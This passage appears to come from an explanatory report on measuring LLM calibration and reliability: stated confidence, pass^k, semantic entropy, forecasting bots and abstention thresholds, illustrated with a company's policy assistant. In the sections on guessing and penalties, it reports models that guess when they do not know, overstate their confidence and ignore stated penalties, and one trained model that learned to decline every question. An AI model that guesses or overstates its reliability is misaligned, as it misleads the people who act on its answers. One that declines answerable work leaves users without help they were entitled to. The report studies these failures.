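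The researchers preregistered the study, publishing their plan before they ran it, and they list where they later departed from it. The study tested 11 models, all now old, on LifeEval and five other question sets. Overall, the models' stated confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%.

On the hardest questions, which allowed a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but their guesses had only a 9.6% chance of being right. On the easiest, which allowed a margin of 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and their chance of being right was 92.0%. Confidence rose by 46 percentage points from the hardest questions to the easiest, while accuracy rose by 82.

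Other subjects showed the same pattern. On logic puzzles from the LSAT, a law school entrance exam, GPT-4o stated an average confidence of 86% and got 36% right. On reading questions from the SAT, it stated an average confidence of 79% and got 93% right.

People also tend to be overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones. A simple explanation is that confidence is a noisy guide to accuracy, so it doesn't fall far enough when questions get hard or rise far enough when they get easy.

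Reasoning models were better calibrated than chat models on LifeEval, with an average calibration error of 0.037 compared with 0.150. Some of them may have memorized the life tables. A judge model found strong signs of memorization in more than 70% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The pattern of overconfidence and underconfidence remained after the researchers removed all suspect responses, but that left fewer than 50 responses for each of these two models.

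The policy assistant's average may hide the same pattern. The assistant could be underconfident about mileage rates and badly overconfident about pension transfers. To check this, the company would need separate reliability diagrams for easy and hard questions, and more labels than it has so far.

### Fifteen models on the same questions

ffrench-Constant and colleagues compared 15 models, which were recent at the time, on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Some questions involved arithmetic or imagining how objects move. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for facts that almost nobody could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Each model answered every question three times. A volunteer with internet access had one minute per question.

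| | Accuracy | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.141 |
| Volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

The researchers conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was not the best calibrated. They rank Claude Opus 4.6 first for calibration, but its Brier score is lower only beyond the third decimal place, and the difference in calibration error is smaller than the variation between Gemini's runs. The rest of the table better supports their point that accuracy doesn't determine calibration. Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly as accurate as Opus 4.6 but had twice the calibration error. Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost as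 accurate as the volunteer but had twice the volunteer's Brier score.

Someone who guessed at random and always stated 25% would expect a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models scored worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was among the newest, yet it scored worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% every time, whether its answers were right or wrong.

On the unknowable questions, the better models tended to state 25% confidence, as the prompt told them to when guessing, but they were right much more often than that. Perhaps some of the wrong options were easier to rule out than the researchers intended.

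### Useful rankings from bad probabilities

A model can be badly overconfident and still give higher chances of success to the problems it is more likely to solve. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model estimated its percentage chance for each, then spent up to three weeks working on them. The researchers set aside 13 of the conjectures, mainly because they were already solved or badly stated.

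Of the remaining 87 conjectures, the model settled nine, with proofs checked in Lean. Its stated chances of success averaged 62%, which implies about 54 successes. Its Brier score was 0.351 (lower is better), whereas stating 10% every time would have scored 0.093.

However, the area under the curve was 0.71. The model settled 4 of the 17 problems it had given at least 75%, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician with limited computing time would have benefited from starting with those 17. The ranking may be less reliable than it looks, because there were only nine successes, and five of them came from two groups of related problems.

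On some tasks, ranking answers by stated confidence does not help identify the correct ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a case study of how models judge an author's age, found that in five of six frontier models, stated confidence was either unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher for wrong answers. Average confidence did differ reliably between models, so a high percentage was better evidence of which model had answered than of whether the answer was right.

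### The case for publishing calibration

Developers could spare their customers some of this work by measuring calibration before they release a model. In September 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argued that they should. They looked at the technical documents for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Every document gave results on dozens of tests, but none reported calibration. The researchers describe their sample as an illustration, not a full survey.

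OpenAI's report on GPT-4 was an earlier exception, showing that training on human preferences had made the model's calibration worse. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* cites later work that offers a reason: training a model to imitate examples tends to keep its confidence calibrated, while training it to earn rewards encourages overconfidence.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that measuring calibration requires only a confidence score and a grade for each answer, and most benchmarks can already supply both. They want leaderboards to add a calibration column and paper reviewers to treat missing calibration results as a flaw in the method. They accept that calibration is harder to measure for long, open-ended answers, because researchers have not agreed on what counts as correct or which part of the text the confidence refers to.

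A model could easily score well in a column for calibration error alone by stating its average accuracy every time. The company would also learn little from that column about its own assistant. GPT-4o was overconfident by 50 points on logic puzzles and underconfident by 14 on reading questions, and nobody could predict from those two figures how well calibrated it would be on questions about parental leave. Published figures would still help customers compare versions of a model on the same test and see when a more accurate version was worse calibrated.

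### Confidence in an answer and in a question

A stated confidence of 70% could mean that the model's answer has a 70% chance of being right, or that the model would answer the question correctly in 70% of attempts. Yang and colleagues distinguish response calibration, which compares confidence with the correctness of a single answer, from capability calibration, which compares confidence with the model's success rate on the question.

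Suppose the assistant answers a question about mileage correctly in seven attempts out of ten and states 70% every time. As an estimate of its success rate, 70% is exactly right, so the capability Brier score is (0.7 − 0.7)² = 0. Marked against the individual answers, the same confidence has an average Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Yang and colleagues prove that the two scores always differ by the variation in correctness:

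capability score = average response score − average of m(1 − m)

where m is the success rate on each question. In the example, m(1 − m) is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

An employee who has received an answer needs to know whether that answer is right. The success rate, m, is more useful before the assistant has replied, for example when software has to decide how many attempts to pay for. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one right answer in k attempts is 1 − (1 − m)^k, which is over 99% for m = 0.7 and k = 4. Someone who had seen a single answer, which was wrong, and took m to be zero would predict that every attempt would fail.

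Estimating m takes a lot of computation because a model must answer each question many times. Yang and colleagues had three fairly small open models answer each question 100 times. No method of obtaining confidence was best for all three. Stated percentages worked well for gpt-oss-20b, while probes were usually better for the other two. On the short factual questions of SimpleQA, Qwen3-8B's stated percentages had a capability Brier score of 0.467, worse than the 0.311 expected from percentages chosen at random.

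### Changing the wording or the meaning

The assistant's confidence in its answer should stay about the same if the company rewords the instructions without changing their meaning. It should usually change if the answer changes from a £40 limit to a £60 limit, because at most one can be right.

Xia and colleagues tested ten ways of estimating confidence against both requirements, using 11 models (none of them recent) and four sets of factual questions. They reworded only the instruction that came with each question, for instance from "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question". They also generated ten answers to each question and compared confidence across answers with the same meaning and across answers with different meanings.

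Nearly all the methods were steady when only the wording changed. On one set of science questions, the average standard deviation across instructions ranged from 1 to 11 percentage points depending on the method, with stated percentages at 1 point. But most methods were almost as steady when the meaning of the answer changed. Stated percentages typically shifted only about 3 points more between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning, and 7 points more on a set of harder questions. P(True) did better, at 18 and 25 points.

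One cause is that some methods hardly use the answer. P(IK) is computed from the question alone, so every answer to that question gets the same confidence. In a simulation, Xia and colleagues found that an estimator that was given each question's difficulty but did not use the answers had almost no calibration error and an area under the curve of 0.83. An estimator can therefore do well on the standard measures just by telling hard questions from easy ones.

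A confidence percentage that reflects only the question's difficulty would still help the policy assistant's reviewers find difficult questions, but it would not help an employee who asked the same question twice and got £40 and then £60, both marked "90% confident". The company can test whether the percentage also reflects the answer by changing a figure in some correct answers, asking the assistant for a new percentage for each, and checking that it falls.

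### Recalibration on fresh labels

Once the company knows how often answers at each stated confidence level are right, it can recalibrate by displaying the observed accuracy instead. A stated 99% becomes 95%, 90% becomes 85% and 70% becomes 75%.

Recalibration on the same 200 answers reduces the calibration error to zero and the Brier score from 0.0875 to 0.0855. The area under the curve stays at 0.68 because the answers are in the same order as before, so recalibration can't make the assistant better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

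The zero is not evidence that the correction works, since the company chose the new percentages to match these answers. The correction, like the judge's prompt, needs to be tested on newly labelled answers. The change from 70% to 75% is especially doubtful because it is based on only 20 answers.

When a model uses many different percentages, evaluators can fit a curve instead. Platt scaling fits a smooth S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers. Isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never fall, so raising the stated confidence never lowers the corrected one. Using isotonic regression, Yang and colleagues reduced the capability Brier score of Qwen3-8B's stated percentages on SimpleQA from 0.467 to 0.027. Small models get few of those questions right, so much of the improvement probably came from replacing high percentages with low ones. For gpt-oss-20b on a mathematics test, where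 its percentages were already good, the same method made the score slightly worse.

The labels that mark answers as right or wrong also have to be accurate. Feng and colleagues fitted corrections to the confidence of two models, using labels from a program that accepted an answer only if it exactly matched a stored one. On 141 new answers, the chosen corrections improved the Brier score by 0.239 when measured with the program's labels, but worsened it by 0.103 when measured with human labels.

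The program had marked 48 of the 115 right answers as wrong, but none of the 26 wrong ones as right. For one of these 48 answers, the model had stated 100% confidence, and the correction lowered this to 72%. The squared error rose from 0 to 0.08 with the correct label, but seemed to fall from 1 to 0.52 with the program's label. Each of the mislabelled answers made lower confidence look more accurate in this way. In a second experiment with new questions, the harm was much smaller, at 0.017, and could have been due to chance.

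The company should therefore use its human labels to recalibrate, and collect new ones whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the policies. The correction can also become outdated when the questions change. If a new pension scheme brings in hundreds of difficult questions, fewer of the answers given with 99% confidence may be right, even though the assistant hasn't changed.

### Forecasts and late answers

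The same measures work for forecasts, with y equal to 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. But by the time enough outcomes are known, a newer model may have replaced the one that made the forecasts. Testing a new model on past events is quicker, but its training data may include the outcomes, or a search may return them.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids this by having AI systems and people forecast the same future events. In spring 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answered the same 99 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The bots could not see the professionals' forecasts. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' probabilities.

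Metaculus uses its own head-to-head score instead of the Brier score. A score of zero is a draw, and a negative score means the bots did worse. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the scores since the comparisons began.

| Season | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
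| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

By 2026, the bots scored almost as well as the professionals, and neither of that year's differences was statistically significant. The 95% interval for the spring difference ran from −4.87 to 2.37. If scores kept varying as much as they did that spring, Metaculus would need more than 800 questions to distinguish a gap of 1.25 points from zero. The professionals scored better on 64% of the spring questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

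In summer, four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, down from nine in spring. Combining more bots did not help. A team of all 274 scored −12.08 because the weaker bots pulled its forecasts away from those of the best.

AI also matches or outperforms people in other comparisons. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) compares models with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, but its human forecasts date from 2024. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat top people on traditional questions. Most of these AI forecasters are specialised systems, and Alexander estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind.

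Alexander lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges. One example is how a Democratic victory in the next election would affect the chances of a stock market crash. A forecaster needs to give one probability of a crash if the Democrats win and another if they lose. Only one of those election results will happen, so the other probability can never be scored.

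## Asking again and rewording the question

Suppose two colleagues ask the policy assistant how much they can claim for a taxi from the airport, and one gets the answer £40 and the other £60. At least one answer is wrong, and the company can tell this without opening the travel policy. It can look for such conflicts by repeating questions, rewording them or asking them again a week later.

Asking a question repeatedly has two uses, which are easy to confuse. If the company has reference answers, it can measure the share of questions that the assistant answers correctly every time. Without them, it can use disagreement between the answers as a sign of error.

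### Right once or right every time

Evaluators use two measures with confusingly similar names. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k tries is right, and pass^k is the probability that all k are right. If each try has the same probability p of being right, and the tries are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

| Accuracy on a single try | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
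| 98% | 99.99998% | 92.2% |
| 90% | 99.99% | 65.6% |
| 70% | 99.2% | 24.0% |

A model that is right 98% of the time would therefore make at least one mistake in four tries on about one question in 13. The right measure depends on how the answers are used. A mathematician with a proof checker can discard the failed proofs and keep one that passes, so pass@k is the relevant figure. Staff who use the policy assistant act on whatever answer they get, so it needs a high pass^k.

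Real tries are not independent in this way, because some questions are harder than others. A model that is always right on 98 of 100 questions and always wrong on the other two has an accuracy of 98%, and its pass^4 and pass@4 are also 98%, because trying again never changes the result. In general, pass^k is the average of m^k over all questions, where m is the success rate on each one. If the policy assistant were always right on 80% of questions and right half the time on the rest, its accuracy would be 90% and its pass^4 would be 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5⁴ = 81%, above the 66% in the table.

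When estimating pass^k from a few tries, it is better to count sets of tries than to raise the success rate to the kth power, which gives estimates that are too high on average. Suppose the assistant gets a question right in five tries out of six. There are 15 ways to pick four of the six tries, and only five of them leave out the wrong answer, so the estimate of pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. Raising 5/6 to the fourth power would give 48%.

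### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind released a test of this kind in November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 simple prompts, some with images. One prompt shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Another asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them.

The prompts in Humanity's First Exam come in 136 families of four. Each family has a seed question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Under the main measure, family pass^4, a model passes a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on all four tries, for a total of 16 correct answers.

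The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but their family pass^4 averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five scored 100% on family pass@4, which requires only one success in four tries. The weakest of the 18 models also solved nearly every family at least once in four tries, but its family pass^4 was 18.6%. Claude Fable 5.2's family pass^4 was 73.7%.

The top scorer, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right on 97.8% of single tries. If it had the same chance of failing on every try, it would get all 16 tries in a family right for 70% of families (0.978¹⁶). If all its errors fell in a few families that it always failed, the figure would be 97.8%. The actual figure was 92.4%, closer to the second case, so most of Astra's errors must be concentrated in a small number of families.

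Models score lower here than they would on a random set of easy questions because of how the seeds were chosen. The researchers tried each candidate four times on five models (two from Google, two from Anthropic and GPT-5.5 from OpenAI) and kept it only if at least one model got it wrong at least once. This rule also favours questions that models get right only some of the time, which widens the gap between family pass@4 and family pass^4.

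Some seeds probably got into the exam by bad luck. Even if every model were right 99% of the time on a certain question, there would be an 18% chance of at least one error in 20 tries. The choice of panel may also have affected the ranking. Google's and Anthropic's models each had eight chances to get a question into the exam, and OpenAI's had four. If newer models share weaknesses with their predecessors, the imbalance would help OpenAI's models a little.

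The questions aren't trivial for people either. At least three of four human raters had to answer each seed correctly, and even after that filter the raters averaged 90.8% accuracy on a single attempt, lower than Astra's accuracy on the whole exam.

For the policy assistant, the kind of error matters more than the total number of errors. Misreading images caused 73% of the wrong answers. In *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, Rojas (2026) reports that the most common types were mistakes about position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23%). Longer reasoning helped much less with images than with text. An assistant that reads written policies would avoid most of these errors, though it could make others that the exam doesn't test, such as overlooking an exception.

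### Agents, faults and rewordings

Each question in Humanity's First Exam needs only one reply, but an agent that changes flight bookings takes many steps, and its tools can fail or change. Rabanser and colleagues tested agents on 26 airline customer service tasks and on the 165 tasks in GAIA, which involve browsing the web and handling files. They divide reliability into four dimensions.

| Dimension | Test | Measures |
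|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Run each task five times under the same conditions | Whether the results match, whether the agent takes the same actions in the same order, and how much time and cost vary |
| Robustness | Reword each instruction five ways, make tools fail with a probability of 20%, and rename fields or change date formats | Accuracy after each change divided by accuracy before it, up to a maximum of 1 |
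| Predictability | Ask the agent how confident it is after each task | Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score |
| Safety | Have a language model look for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers report safety separately because an average could conceal a rare disaster.

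Reliability improved less than accuracy both in the first version of the study, which the researchers summarised in *New Paper* in February 2026, and in the updated one, which adds models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In the updated results, reliability rose moderately in airline customer service and hardly at all on GAIA. (The February summary also gives a range of 30% to 75% for how consistent the results were, but the researchers later corrected a mistake in that calculation.)

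Part of the difference between accuracy and reliability may come from the way the study measures consistency. The score for a task is

(2s − 1)²

where s is the share of runs that succeed. An agent scores 1 if it succeeds five times out of five, 0.36 for four and 0.04 for three. It also scores 1 if it fails every time. Suppose an old agent always failed a hard task and a new one completes it in three runs out of five. The new agent is more useful, but its consistency on that task has dropped from 1 to 0.04. Another reason is that most models already scored near the maximum when tools failed or data formats changed, so those parts of the average had little room to rise.

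With only five runs, the measure also gives too high a score to an agent that succeeds at random half the time. The agent should score zero, but its expected score is 0.2, because five runs can't split evenly between successes and failures, and some split more unevenly than three to two.

Still, the basic finding does not depend on this formula. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, the dashboard for the study, reports a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k for every model. Agents that can complete a task often fail when they try it again. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so. The researchers suggest that larger models know more ways to approach a task, so their runs can vary more.

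Agents had more trouble with reworded instructions than with broken tools. Most handled tool failures, but some were sensitive to differences as small as that between "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan". This is the most relevant result for the policy assistant because staff at the company will word their questions in hundreds of ways.

The company could run a similar test by writing a second wording of each of the 200 labelled questions. The new wording must keep the right answer the same. For example, "How much parental leave does a new father get?" can become "My wife is due in May, how long can I take off?" But adding "I only started in March" would change the right answer, because the exception for first-year staff would apply.

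The company should then compare the results question by question. If the assistant gets 20 of 200 original questions wrong and 20 different ones wrong after rewording, its accuracy is 90% both times. Dividing one accuracy by the other, as Rabanser and colleagues do, gives a perfect score of 1, although the result changed on 40 questions.

### The same questions every day

Repeating a question within one hour can't reveal a problem that starts next month, when a search engine ranks pages differently or a developer updates the model. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report on its project to test chatbots over time, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff then marked the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand, on subjects including voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

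Many of the answers were accurate, and no model repeated the main piece of misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. Models were clearly inconsistent in only a handful of cases, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. Other errors were more regular. Models presented old figures as current, and several gave the rules for one part of the UK as if they applied to all of it. The policy assistant made a similar mistake when it gave London's hotel limit to someone going to Berlin.

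Twenty-two questions chosen by fact-checkers are too few to estimate an overall error rate, and the charity doesn't claim they are a random sample. Asking the same questions every day is more useful for showing when an answer changes and whether it should have. If the taxi limit rises on 1 April, an assistant that gives the same answer in March and April is consistent but wrong in April. The company could ask 20 common questions every morning and have somebody check any answer that changes, or that stays the same after the relevant policy changes.

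### Semantic entropy

These tests need reference answers, which most of the 10,000 questions a month don't have. The company can still ask the model the same question ten times and see how much the answers vary. Comparing the exact wording would exaggerate the variation, because "£40" and "up to £40" are worded differently but mean the same thing.

Semantic entropy solves this by grouping answers by meaning before measuring their spread. Kuhn and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues brought it to wide attention in 2024 as a way to detect hallucinations. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, which a language model can judge. The entropy is then

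H = −Σ p_g × ln p_g

where p_g is the share of answers in group g and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose ten answers about the taxi limit split 7–2–1:

| Meaning | Answers | Share | −share × ln(share) |
|---|---|---|---|
| £40 | 7 | 0.7 | 0.250 |
| £60 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.322 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.1 | 0.230 |
| **Total** | **10** | **1** | **0.802** |

The entropy of ten answers ranges from 0, if they all have the same meaning, to ln 10, or 2.30, if they all have different meanings. The three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 invented for Adam Kalai would have an entropy of ln 3, or 1.10, the highest possible for three answers. A fuller version of the measure weights each answer by its token probabilities instead of counting them all equally.

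The result describes the question as a whole, so an employee who got £40 and one who got £60 would both see 0.802. To rate a single answer, the company could use the share of samples that agree with it, which is 70% for £40 and 20% for £60. Before treating that share as the probability that the answer is right, the company would need to check it against labelled answers, as it would a stated percentage.

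Long answers are harder to group. Two answers about travel expenses might agree on taxis and meals but differ on hotels, so they would count as different even though most of their content matches. It is better to split such answers into claims and check each claim for disagreement.

### The same wrong answer ten times

If the assistant's search keeps finding last year's travel policy, all ten answers may give last year's taxi limit. The entropy is then 0, just as it would be if all ten gave the correct limit. Asking again can reveal an error only if the model doesn't make it every time.

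Nine of the 20 errors in the labelled sample were outdated rules. If the whole month followed that pattern and the assistant repeated those errors every time, disagreement between its answers could reveal at most 550 of the 1,000 wrong answers. The quotation search could also catch at most 550, but not the same 550, because it finds outdated rules and misses omitted exceptions and misread questions. The assistant may make some of the errors the search misses on only some tries, so the two checks could work well together.

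How well asking again and rewording work depends on how often the assistant repeats each kind of error, which is easy to measure. The company can take the 20 questions the assistant got wrong, ask each one ten times, and see which wrong answers recur. The assistant will probably omit an exception every time if it never receives the paragraph that contains it, but may omit the exception only some of the time if it receives the paragraph and sometimes overlooks it.

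Repeated errors also limit how much the company can gain by giving staff the most common of several answers. Suppose the assistant always gives either the right answer to a question or the same wrong one. If it is right in 70% of independent tries, the majority of five tries is right 84% of the time. If it is right in only 40%, the majority is right 32% of the time, which is worse than asking once.

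### Questions with several right answers

Correct answers can also disagree, which can make a reliable model look unreliable. "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War" has two right answers. A model that knew both and named each half the time would always be right, but its answers would have an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69.

In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) wrote 539 sets of three related questions and used them to test 16 ways of measuring uncertainty. One question in each set had a single right answer, one had several, and one was too vague to answer without asking what the user meant. The five models they used, including GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, are all old.

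To compare the methods, they discarded the most uncertain answers first, up to 75% of the total, and measured how much the quality of the rest improved. A score of 0 means a method did no better than discarding answers at random, and 1 means it discarded them in the best possible order. The table gives the averages for five of the methods.

| Method | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with vague questions |
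|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic density | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Number of different meanings | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.34 |

Semantic density, a newer method, rates each answer by how close the other samples are to it in meaning. It did best on questions with one right answer, but its score fell by more than a third on questions with several. The score for stated confidence fell by more than half. Semantic entropy scored highest of all 16 methods on questions with several right answers, though only by a small margin.

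Token probabilities came within about 0.01 of semantic entropy in every column, and they require only one answer instead of several. For short factual answers, a company whose model supplies token probabilities may therefore gain very little from paying for repeated samples. Counting the different meanings had the lowest score in two of the three columns, probably because it ignores how many answers share each meaning. A 7–2–1 split and a 4–3–3 split both contain three meanings, but their entropies are 0.80 and 1.09.

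Goloburda and colleagues also cite Tomov and colleagues (2026), who found that such methods could perform little better than chance when the uncertainty came from the question rather than from gaps in the model's knowledge.

Vague questions cause the opposite problem to questions with several right answers. A model may use the same interpretation each time, so its answers agree even though the user's meaning is unclear. If an employee asks "How much leave do I get?" ten times, the assistant might assume he means holidays and say 25 days every time. An employee who is about to become a father might mean paternity leave, so he would need the assistant to ask which kind he meant.

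## Deciding which answers to accept and which to send to a person

The company now has a judge's verdict and a stated confidence for each of the policy assistant's answers, and it can compare the confidence with human labels. It needs a rule for using both to decide which answers go straight to staff and which go to a reviewer first. The rule depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than a delay.

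### Setting the threshold

Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, declining to answer earns nothing and a wrong answer loses L points. An answer with a probability p of being right has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero only when p is greater than L ÷ (1 + L). If t stands for that threshold, the penalty that produces it is

L = t ÷ (1 − t)

A penalty of 1 point gives a threshold of 50%, 3 points gives 75% and 9 points gives 90%. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) cites a 1970 paper by Chow for the result that answering only above such a threshold is the best policy.

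For the company, accepting an answer without review counts as answering, and sending it to a reviewer counts as declining. The table shows the result of applying a 90% threshold to the assistant's three confidence groups, if the whole month follows the pattern of the 200 labelled answers.

| Stated confidence | Right | Answers a month | Expected score per answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 6,000 | 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 | 3,000 |
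| 90% | 85% | 3,000 | 0.85 − 0.15 × 9 = −0.5 | −1,500 |
| 70% | 75% | 1,000 | 0.75 − 0.25 × 9 = −1.5 | −1,500 |

Only the top group is worth accepting automatically. Accepting it gives 60% coverage, with 300 wrong answers among the 6,000 accepted and 700 among the 4,000 sent to reviewers. Accepting everything would score zero, no better than sending everything to a person.

The calculation uses each group's measured accuracy. If the company accepted every answer with a stated confidence of 90% or more, it would also accept the second group and lose half the points it had gained. Even the top group may only just qualify, because 114 right answers out of 120 give an interval for its accuracy of about 90% to 98%.

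The company can work out t from its own costs. If a review costs r and an uncorrected error costs e, accepting an answer is cheaper when (1 − p) × e is less than r, which means that

p > 1 − r ÷ e

Suppose five minutes of a reviewer's time costs £2.50. If an error costs £25, the threshold is 90%. Quoting last year's taxi limit costs £10, which gives a threshold of 75%, and a mistake about parental leave costs £200, which gives 98.75%. The company could therefore send every parental leave answer to a person and accept taxi answers from the top two groups, provided that the groups are as accurate on taxis as they are overall. The average error in the labelled sample costs roughly £65.50, which would give a single threshold of 96%. That is too high for taxi answers and too low for parental leave answers, and even the top group would need review.

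### Why ordinary tests reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues want AI benchmarks to use the same scoring. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Suppose two models each know 70 of 100 answers. The first says "I don't know" to the other 30, while the second guesses and gets 6 right. The second model scores 76 and the first scores 70. If each wrong answer lost 3 points, the second model would score 76 − 72 = 4 and the first would still score 70.

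The original OpenAI preprint examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine marked answers as either right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave it only partial credit. Developers choose models and training methods partly by their scores on such tests, so models continue to guess.

Some human exams subtract points for wrong answers, and students are told beforehand. Kalai and colleagues propose doing the same for models by stating the penalty, or an equivalent reward for abstaining, in the prompt. They tested this on the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all of which have successors. They also tried to reduce hallucination by having the model answer twice and abstain if the answers conflict. Under ordinary scoring, this method lowered GPT-5's score from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer who wanted a high score would have rejected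 it. With a stated penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, it raised the score from 0.18 to 0.30.

Without the double-checking, all four models scored below zero when the threshold was 75% or 90%, which is worse than a program would have scored by replying "I don't know" to every question.

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects that better scoring can't solve the problem, because the design of the models leaves them no way to detect that they lack grounds for an answer. On this view, "I don't know" is just another phrase a model learns to produce in certain contexts. The objection goes too far, since models' confidence often separates right answers from wrong ones much better than chance. But it is right that better scoring doesn't supply missing knowledge, and a model could learn to abstain on the wrong questions.

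Another objection is that AI companies have no economic incentive to fix hallucination, a view Tangermann attributes in *Cure Worse Than the Disease* to Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield. This objection may apply less to business software, because a company that pays for 1,000 mistakes a month has a different incentive from one that sells a chatbot to the public.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge some limits of their approach. Users rarely state a threshold when they ask a question, so a test that states one is less like real use. Sorting replies into right, wrong and abstaining also leaves no category for a useful hedge, such as "sometime in autumn" when asked for a birthday.

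### Models that ignore the penalty

The proposal works best if models can adjust to a stated penalty, and the evidence on that is mixed. The four models in Kalai and colleagues' test abstained more as the threshold rose. But in *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 leading models that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time at every level. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the same with penalties from 0.1 to 100. Telling the models to use their own confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

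Wang and colleagues then used a program, instead of the models themselves, to discard answers whose stated confidence was below the threshold. On a set of very hard questions with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the scores of all ten models. GPT-5-mini's score rose from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale that adjusts for the size of the penalty. All ten scores were still below zero, so abstaining every time would have scored higher. The models' average stated confidence ranged from 51% to 94% on questions they mostly got wrong, and a threshold can't work well until those confidences are recalibrated.

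The wording of the prompt can change a model's abstention rate more than the threshold does. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models and added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain". At a threshold of 75%, this raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With the line included, raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, a higher threshold made the models abstain slightly less. A high abstention rate is therefore poor evidence that a model abstains according to how likely its answer is to be correct.

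Training can change a model's behavior in ways that prompting doesn't. Mohamadi and colleagues trained copies of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on mathematics problems, varying the penalty for wrong answers between copies. The last two columns of the table below show their results under two scoring rules.

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 10 |
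|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | 6% | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.75% | 34% | 60 | 35 |

Training with a penalty of 1 nearly halved the errors and reduced right answers by one percentage point. The heavier penalty removed more than half of the remaining errors, but the model also stopped answering many problems it could have solved. In a separate experiment on logic puzzles, a model trained with a penalty of 20 learned to decline everything. A single model trained to follow the penalty stated in the prompt changed its behavior only slightly when that penalty changed, so a developer would need a different model for each level of risk.

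The policy assistant runs on a commercial model that the company can't retrain. Keeping the threshold in the company's own software is safer, because raising it there from 90% to 95% reliably reduces the number of answers accepted.

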